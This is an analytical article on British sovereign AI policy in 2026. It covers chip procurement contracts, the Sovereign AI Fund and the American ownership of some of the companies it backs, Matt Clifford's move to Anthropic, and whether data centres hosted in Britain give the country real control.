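On 8 December the government said it had "delivered" more than £300 million of investment in computing hardware in six months. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) counts signed contracts, multi-year commitments and invitations to apply for research grants, so the cash paid out is probably much lower. Results so far include bursaries for 700 undergraduates and a laboratory running real AI tasks on British hardware.

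Nearly half of the £300 million is the advance commitment to buy chips. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) puts the contracts at £146.8 million, shared between Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The three companies are developing chips for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out, calculates with light instead of electrons. The government had planned to award the contracts in the summer.

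These contracts are probably the best result so far. A young chip company struggles to find its first large customer because buyers want proof that the product works at scale, which it can't provide without a buyer. The government expects the deals to create 450 jobs, or about £326,000 of contracts per job, though it should also get useful chips for the money. If the chips work, Britain will have more suppliers to choose from. It will still need foreign factories because, as the Hardware Plan acknowledges, only a few places make the most advanced chips.

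American companies are also part of the plan. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, will lead the venture fund that the British Business Bank is supporting, if the deal passes final checks. Amazon has offered British chip designers up to £25 million in cloud credits. Both could help the British companies grow, but the credits will also give their engineers a reason to build on Amazon's cloud.

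### How the Sovereign AI Fund works

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in young companies, as a venture capital fund does. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes investments of up to £10 million, on market terms and alongside private investors. The government-owned company British Technology Investments holds the shares, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. Start-ups can also get fast-track visas for ten researchers, grants for datasets or automated laboratories, and free time on public supercomputers.

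The £500 million may have to pay for much of this. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* puts the planned procurement contracts at up to £5 million each and £96 million in total by March 2030. The US International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* reports a planned grants programme of up to $215 million (about £160 million). If both come out of the £500 million, roughly £245 million is left for shares, enough for about 24 investments of the maximum size.

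The fund is small by international standards. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a law firm's analysis, compares it with a planned €5 billion European Union fund that will invest €100 million or more at a time. Gregory Mostyn, a British founder, told UKTN (2026) that Britain already had plenty of early-stage capital, but that companies had to go to the United States for the largest funding rounds. The fund is therefore most useful before British companies reach the stage when they tend to gain American owners.

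Sovereign AI's published terms deal more with where a company works than with who owns it. Applicants for computing time had to show that they did substantial AI research and development in Britain. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the fund will pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to restructure as a UK limited company. A company that met both conditions could still be wholly owned by an American. Bristows, another law firm, noted in April that similar national funds often seek a promise to keep research in the country, and that it was unclear whether this one would.

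Small stakes on market terms give little protection against a foreign takeover. Suppose the fund pays £10 million for 5 per cent of a chip designer, and an American company later offers £1 billion for the whole business. The other shareholders can accept, and many investment agreements allow a majority to make small shareholders sell too. The fund would receive £50 million, five times its investment, but Britain would lose the kind of company the fund exists to keep.

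The fund has some rights that an ordinary shareholder may lack. Mishcon de Reya reports that the fund has signed five "right of first refusal" deals, which normally let the holder match another buyer's offer. These deals would help only if ministers were willing to pay the offered price. Ministers can block takeovers only on national security grounds.

### Darling's claim about American ownership

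Tom Darling of The New Contract, a campaign group, reports in *Who owns the future?* (2026) that more than a third of the companies the fund has backed are American-owned. The group obtained the figures through freedom of information requests. Darling also reports that the government attached no conditions to stop the companies from moving abroad or selling to larger American firms. The Digital Sovereignty Brief, which is sympathetic to his argument, advised readers to treat the figure as Darling's own until someone independent had examined the disclosures.

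The figure could cover companies in quite different situations. Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that the fund has backed, began as part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Other companies may have British founders and staff but an American holding company, which American investors often ask for. The fund offered to pay for restructuring, which suggests that it expected some companies to be set up this way. It also matters whether Darling counted companies that received only computing time, because the taxpayer owns no part of them. The fund had probably backed few companies by July. If it had backed twelve, five American-owned ones would have been enough for his headline.

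The government's published aims suggest how it would answer the GOV.UK founder's warning. Sovereign AI rejects a "sovereign wall" around every layer of the technology and prefers a "sovereign edge" in fields where Britain could lead. In a ministerial answer, the government said it will judge the fund partly by how well it grows important AI companies and anchors them in the UK. By that standard, an American-owned laboratory that employs 200 researchers in London could count as a success.

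Darling's second finding is therefore more damaging than his first. Ministers can defend investing in an American-owned company if they care mainly about where it operates. But if he is right about the missing conditions, they have no contractual way to keep it in Britain.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, joined Anthropic in early September as managing director of international affairs. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) argues that British start-ups will now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who gained his contacts as their champion.

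Clifford also chaired ARIA, which has £800 million of public money to award. Darling thought an Anthropic executive should not see confidential information about companies his employer might want to buy. He named four start-ups that Anthropic had acquired, including the biotech company Coefficient Bio, which it bought for a reported $400 million.

Clifford said Anthropic cared about giving the public "real agency" over the technology. He first offered to withdraw from ARIA's decisions about Anthropic. On 7 September, after MPs and others had objected, he said he would step down as chair so that his new job did not become "a distraction". He said nobody had asked him to resign. Dom Hallas runs the Startup Coalition, a trade body for the companies Darling is worried about. He welcomed the appointment and called Anthropic "the most British-coded major lab". A company with senior British staff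 may indeed be more willing to invest in Britain and listen to its government.

The arrangement is weak because Clifford planned to stay as interim chair for six months, until about March 2027. During that time, ARIA's laboratory will be testing British chips, which it is meant to show to frontier AI companies under the Hardware Plan. Anthropic could use early test results to decide which chips to buy or which start-ups to bid for. Clifford might still see those results even if he withdrew from decisions about Anthropic. Nobody has shown that he misused any information, but appointing a different interim chair would have removed the risk.

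### Data centres that Britain hosts but does not control

The government expects private companies to pay for most of the data centres Britain needs. It offers them faster planning decisions, help with grid connections and designated sites called AI Growth Zones. On Budget day, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimated that Britain would need 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

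That is about three times the capacity of every British data centre operating at the end of 2025, including those that do no AI work. Professor Maria Savona made the count for the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, an academic research centre, and the Digital Sovereignty Brief reported it. She found 348 sites with about 2 gigawatts in operation, and another 10.88 gigawatts that developers had announced or received permission to build. Ten groups held about three-fifths of the operating capacity, and a small number of global companies owned or controlled nearly all of it. Savona used a commercial directory, so her figures are approximate, and an announcement is much weaker evidence of future capacity than construction under way.

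OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with the chip company Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that would provide the computers, but withdrew in April 2026. The Guardian later obtained official records about the project's site in North Tyneside. They suggested that about £20 billion of the £30 billion headline investment had only ever been "potential", and that the partners had put the project together in a hurry before a political announcement.

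The problem in Lanarkshire is electricity. The government said that renewable power generated on the site would supply a data centre of about a gigawatt, but the Guardian found that the developer held only about a tenth of the land needed to generate it. The developer and the government now accept that the site will need the national grid, where new connections take eight to ten years. A project that joined the queue in 2026 could wait until 2034 or later, well after the Treasury's target date. The site's £543 million community fund depends on future revenue.

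Healey promised in the Budget to speed up grid connections, but Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reported the next day that projects were also stuck in planning. In July the government tried to speed up planning by abolishing compulsory consultation before developers apply to build nationally significant projects, a change ministers said could save up to a year. A 300-megawatt campus at Ebbsfleet in Kent is one of three data-centre schemes already using the national process, and its first building should open in 2030.

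Even a completed data centre in Britain may not be under British control, which is what matters during a cutoff. Its location determines which grid it uses and which country's police can enter it. Its owner takes the profits and can sell it. But whoever rents the machines or runs their software often decides which customers and programs can use them. In July a London investment firm was buying Volta, a small data centre near the City, from a company with a French owner. The sale would bring the building into British ownership but would not necessarily change who used its computers.

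Stargate UK had a British location and a British company providing the computers, but it depended on OpenAI, and ministers could not make OpenAI stay. Isambard-AI in Bristol runs on American chips, but British officials decide who may use it. This difference helps to explain why the Oxford researchers found that Britain has sovereign control of so little of the computing capacity it hosts.

The Treasury argues mainly that data centres in Britain would give the country more options if computing power became scarce around the world. That is reasonable in a shortage, when the government might be able to give hospitals priority. But hosting Fable 5 in Britain would not have kept it available in June 2026.

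### What would have helped in June 2026

In *UK Sovereign AI*, the University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, linked the American suspension to the hardware spending and called the loss of Fable 5 "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". But the government had published the Hardware Plan four days before the American order, so the plan was not a response to it. More chips would not have restored access to Fable 5, though they would have given Britain somewhere to run a different model.

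Isambard-AI could already do that. A start-up can get up to a million GPU hours through Sovereign AI, where one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour. Over an eighteen-day suspension, that would keep about 2,300 chips running day and night, or roughly two-fifths of the machine. That share could have run open-weight models for a large number of public servants, but researchers would have had to give up their time on it, and departments would have needed to connect and test their systems beforehand.

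Some of the October security money could make Britain more exposed to a suspension of access to foreign AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models at the new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. If access were suspended, the laboratory might be unable to use the credits. The National Cyber Shield will rely on AI agents, and the National Cyber Security Centre accepts that it can build the system only with frontier AI laboratories. Both projects may still be worth the money, but they need a tested fallback. The £24 million for cyber security in public services is safer, because basic measures such as replacing insecure software work without a frontier model.

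Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, which signed the £20 billion letter, told SC Media UK that a business could host its systems in Britain, use open-weight models and prepare to change suppliers, yet still depend on foreign companies for the most capable AI. He called this "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Operational sovereignty is much cheaper than strategic sovereignty and would be enough for most organisations during an eighteen-day suspension.

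Most of the Sovereign AI Fund and the Hardware Plan is aimed at economic growth. In *Our mission*, Sovereign AI states that it aims to create globally leading companies in a few promising sectors. If one of these companies makes something that American companies cannot do without, it could give Britain the leverage ministers want, but that would take years. The Treasury cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Even the lower figure would leave the country about 4 per cent more productive after a decade than it would otherwise be. However, most of that gain would come from using AI, which British companies can do with American models.

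In July the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wrote to Narayan that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" instead of a country able to shape the technology. The council asked ministers to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment, and decide where dependence was acceptable. Koopman (2026) reported the letter on 19 October in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*.

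It also suggested testing British models in public services, including health care and national security, with time on the national supercomputers. Ministers would consider an open-source model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed, and Britain would keep its access to the best foreign systems. These trials could provide evidence that the larger programmes lack, because a hospital that had tried a British model on its own scans would know before the next suspension whether the model was good enough to use.

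The £100 million procurement scheme is the closest the government has come to reducing dependence on foreign AI. It opened on 31 August with competitions in NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence and the security of AI agents, according to the government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The scheme can pay small companies in advance and lets them keep the intellectual property they create. But a British company's product may still run on a foreign model, and the defence competition is for ways to connect military systems to "frontier AI capabilities", which for now would mostly mean American models.
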